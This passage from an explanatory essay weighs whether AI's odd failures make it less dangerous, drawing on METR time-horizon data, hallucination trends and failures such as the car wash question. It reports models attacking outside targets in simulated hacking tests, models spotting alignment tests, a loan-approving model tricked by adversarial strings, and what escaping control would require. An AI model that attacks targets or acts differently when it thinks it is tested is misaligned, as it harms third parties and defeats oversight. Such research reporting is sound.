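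Alternatively, the model may have been able to recognise the harm when asked about it but failed to use that knowledge during a long, difficult task. In many of the replays in which it attacked, its written reasoning never mentioned harm to real people. Such a lapse would in a sense be a failure of skill, but it would not be reassuring, because the model could still plan and carry out an attack.

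Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while none of the other six tried in more than 8%. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. This partly supports the objection, since a less resourceful system would meet more such obstacles. It also suggests that Mythos 5 would attack more often if it became better at getting round them.

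Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often, or not at all. They were also more likely to recognise that they were being tested for alignment, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that didn't look like tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a related reason. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning described its tool results as fabricated.

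### Accidents and loss of control

An AI can also do great harm through incompetence. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, warned in 2026 of a disaster caused by AI doing something stupid. The announcement of his Royal Society lecture that February, *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), describes systems like ChatGPT as appearing to be confident, articulate experts on any subject. That appearance makes such a disaster more likely, because people are more likely to act on a stupid answer if it seems to come from an expert.

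Carlini worries less about a single catastrophic failure than about small ones repeated on a huge scale. Landlords already use AI to screen tenants, and employers use it to screen job applicants. The people it wrongly rejects have no way of knowing why. Carlini wrote in 2025 that AI systems neither flag a task that is beyond their ability nor learn to do it, whereas an employee will usually do both. He expects companies to use AI systems even where people would do the job better, because the systems are so cheap and never tire.

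Carlini finds it entirely plausible that an AI could cause a billion dollars of harm spread across a few hundred million people, or a few dollars each. Few people would notice a loss of that size, let alone trace it to an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to fix or withdraw a system after early failures, but people can't do so until somebody notices the failures.

Mistakes also give attackers something to exploit. Carlini imagines a bank that uses a model to review business loan applications. Somebody discovers that a string of nonsense characters makes the model approve obviously fraudulent applications, and uses it to obtain thousands of loans. The attacker can keep trying strings until one works and then reuse it, so a flaw that rarely matters in honest use could cost the bank a lot of money.

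AISafety.info is mainly concerned with a different danger, loss of control, in which an AI pursues something its makers didn't intend and people can't stop it. Carlini puts everyday harms and human extinction on a single spectrum, where worse harms require more capable AI. The spectrum fits phishing and surveillance well but accidents less well, because more capable systems should make fewer stupid mistakes per decision, while loss of control becomes more feasible. A silly mistake is therefore direct evidence of a risk of accidents, but it doesn't show that a system is likely to escape human control.

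Failing easy tasks may even be evidence, for now, that a system can't escape human control. To escape, it would probably have to carry out a long plan against people trying to stop it, with few chances to start again once they noticed. UK AISI discovered the July incident after its security team detected unusual data transfers. Errors protect people most when a system needs a long plan and has few chances to restart it, provided the errors are of a kind that would derail the plan. How long that protection lasts depends on how quickly the errors go away.

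## Whether the mistakes are going away

The objection's third premise is that future AI will keep failing at easy tasks as current AI does. People who reply that the mistakes are going away may mean that developers fix particular errors, such as the miscount in "strawberry", that models fail less often on average across a large set of tasks, or that models are becoming less prone to fail where nobody expected it. Each of these can happen without the others. A company that trains its model on the strawberry question fixes one error and changes almost nothing else. A model whose score rises from 90% to 95% has halved its failures, but the remaining ones may be as odd as before, and sceptics like Mitchell expect that oddness to last.

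### Four failures over time

Models got better at counting letters mainly through a general change, which was to write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked this way and could usually count the Rs in "strawberry". Spelling out a word separates letters that are grouped together in tokens, and it works for other words too. But spelling helps only when the model does it. ChatGPT used a faster version of GPT-5, which did little reasoning, for questions that looked easy. Soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025, users got it to say that "blueberry" has three Bs.

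The Pokémon case is harder to judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that got stuck in loops, came out in February 2025. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished a game from the same series. But an independent programmer had written software that read the map from the game's memory and gave it to Gemini as text, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the map. A fair comparison would give both models the same software.

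KataGo's blind spot survived attempts to patch it. In the best-known attack, the opponent gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo fails to respond to the danger until it is too late. Training on such positions taught KataGo to resist the known attacks. Researchers then trained new attacking programs that beat the improved versions in other ways, most of them variations on the ring. According to If Anyone Builds It, engineers still had no robust defence two years after the discovery. KataGo is a specialised program, so LLMs may not follow the same pattern, but it clearly shows that a system can be very skilled on average and still have a lasting weakness.

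The newest of the four failures spread online in early 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question once and then ten more times. On the first try, 42 of the 53 answered that the person should walk, according to felix089's *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, a February 2026 forum post about the test. Of the 11 that got it right, only 5 did so consistently. GPT-5 was right 7 times in 10, which looks like poor reliability. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were wrong every time, although GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5.

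Later polls by Opper, the company that ran the test, suggest that the industry had not fully fixed the error. In *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 votes were still for walking. In another poll, models voted 22 to 12 for walking, and GPT-5.4 Mini was among those that got it wrong. These polls mix small, cheap models with strong ones, so they can't show how well the best models of late 2026 perform.

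The question's fame also makes a right answer harder to interpret. Sonar Pro, one of the models Opper polled, correctly answered that you should take the car, but its answer mentioned the "AI car wash test" by name. It may have recognised the question without working it out. *The Car Wash Test*, a blog post, says the models that passed did so for the wrong reasons, including web access and a "thinking mode" that lets the model reason at length. That seems fair about web access but not about reasoning, which also helps with unpublished questions.

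*The Carwash Test, Part II*, a post on another blog, argues that we learn nothing about the next failure by catching one. For example, image generators learned to draw hands with five fingers without getting better at showing events in the right order. This is a good argument against being reassured by patches, but it goes too far as a general rule, because having models reason before answering has helped with more than one kind of mistake.

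### How METR measures progress

Four anecdotes can't show how reliable models are on average. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, come closer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which models usually finish much faster.

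METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. The AI model then makes six separate attempts at each task. METR fits a curve through the results that relates the model's chance of success to the task's length. One way to write such a curve is

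p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon.

The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon because a model succeeds that often only on easier tasks, and the gap is wide because the curve falls slowly. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons in August 2025 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply that b is about 0.8, which puts the 99% horizon at about half a minute. That is only an extrapolation, since METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. But it explains why the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the headline figure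 is for 50% success, not 90% or 99%. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

A 50% horizon also hides how uneven a model's performance is. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So knowing how long a task takes people isn't enough to tell whether the model can do it. That could remain true even if the horizon doubled many times.

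### How fast the horizon has grown

In April 2025 AISafety.info said that the horizon had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours in two years, after about 3.4 doublings.

Growth has since sped up. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. At the 89-day rate, one hour would grow to nearly 300 hours in two years.

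*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly a forecast went out of date. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. By early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks, and few of the rest were long enough to test it. By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

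METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 100 hours in two years.

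The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time might also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

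For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

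Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the acceleration is hard to dispute only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone looking only at the public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

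### Whether the trend carries over to ordinary work

The main objection to these figures is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. They come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier conversations or a company's habits, and have results that a program can score. METR agrees that they are "cleaner" than real jobs, and found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, although the tasks behind it come from software engineering.

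*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released on AI's performance on the companies' internal work. At 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimate for the best models on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. METR did not measure the longer horizons directly; Naam derived them from scores on a different index. Critics have also suggested that some of the internal tasks were impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are.

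The best reply is that the objection concerns the level more than the trend. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from very different levels. If real work were always 33 times harder than the tests in this sense, models would reach any given horizon there about five doublings later, or a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the trend from June to October. If the gap keeps widening, the reply fails, though four months of data from one company can't settle whether it will.

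METR's November update gives the sceptics some support. Its staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because developers can automatically reward a model in training for a correct proof or a working program, while a good choice of research question may take years to recognise. Designing an AI test is hard for people too, so failing at it isn't a silly mistake, but the result suggests that rapid progress on checkable tasks may not bring equal progress on other tasks.

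### Signs that some weaknesses last

A newer model can be worse than an older one in some respects, as hallucination rates in 2025 showed. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 made up answers about 37% of the time, compared with nearly 60% for the older GPT-4o, but that OpenAI's latest reasoning models hallucinated more than their predecessors. On OpenAI's own questions about public figures, o3 made up answers 33% of the time, while the earlier o1 did so 16% of the time.

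The rise in hallucinations did not continue. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that when GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. That comparison used typical ChatGPT questions with web search switched on, so some of the gain may come from looking things up, and it is weak evidence of how accurate the model is without search. Still, the result showed, within months of the o3 figures, that reasoning models do not have to hallucinate more.

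Brookings also cites a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body for AI researchers. Of the 475 researchers surveyed, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people in every area. The weaknesses the report listed included long-term planning, continual learning, and generalising beyond the training data.

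Much has changed since then. In July 2025 Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even at the level of an ordinary technician. Sixteen months later METR judged that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Models have also become much better at long software tasks, which need at least some planning. But the researchers may still have been right about the question they answered, which was about scaling up the approaches of the time. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. If new methods did, general intelligence could arrive soon even if the 76% were right.

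AI has overcome so many supposed limits that "AI will never do this" is now a weak forecast without a reason to think that particular weakness will last. Still, this record can't show that every weakness will be overcome. Developers can train a model on the car wash question once they have heard of it, because the answer is easy to check, but they can't train it on a mistake that nobody has found yet. Even a known mistake can be hard to fix, as KataGo's blind spot was.
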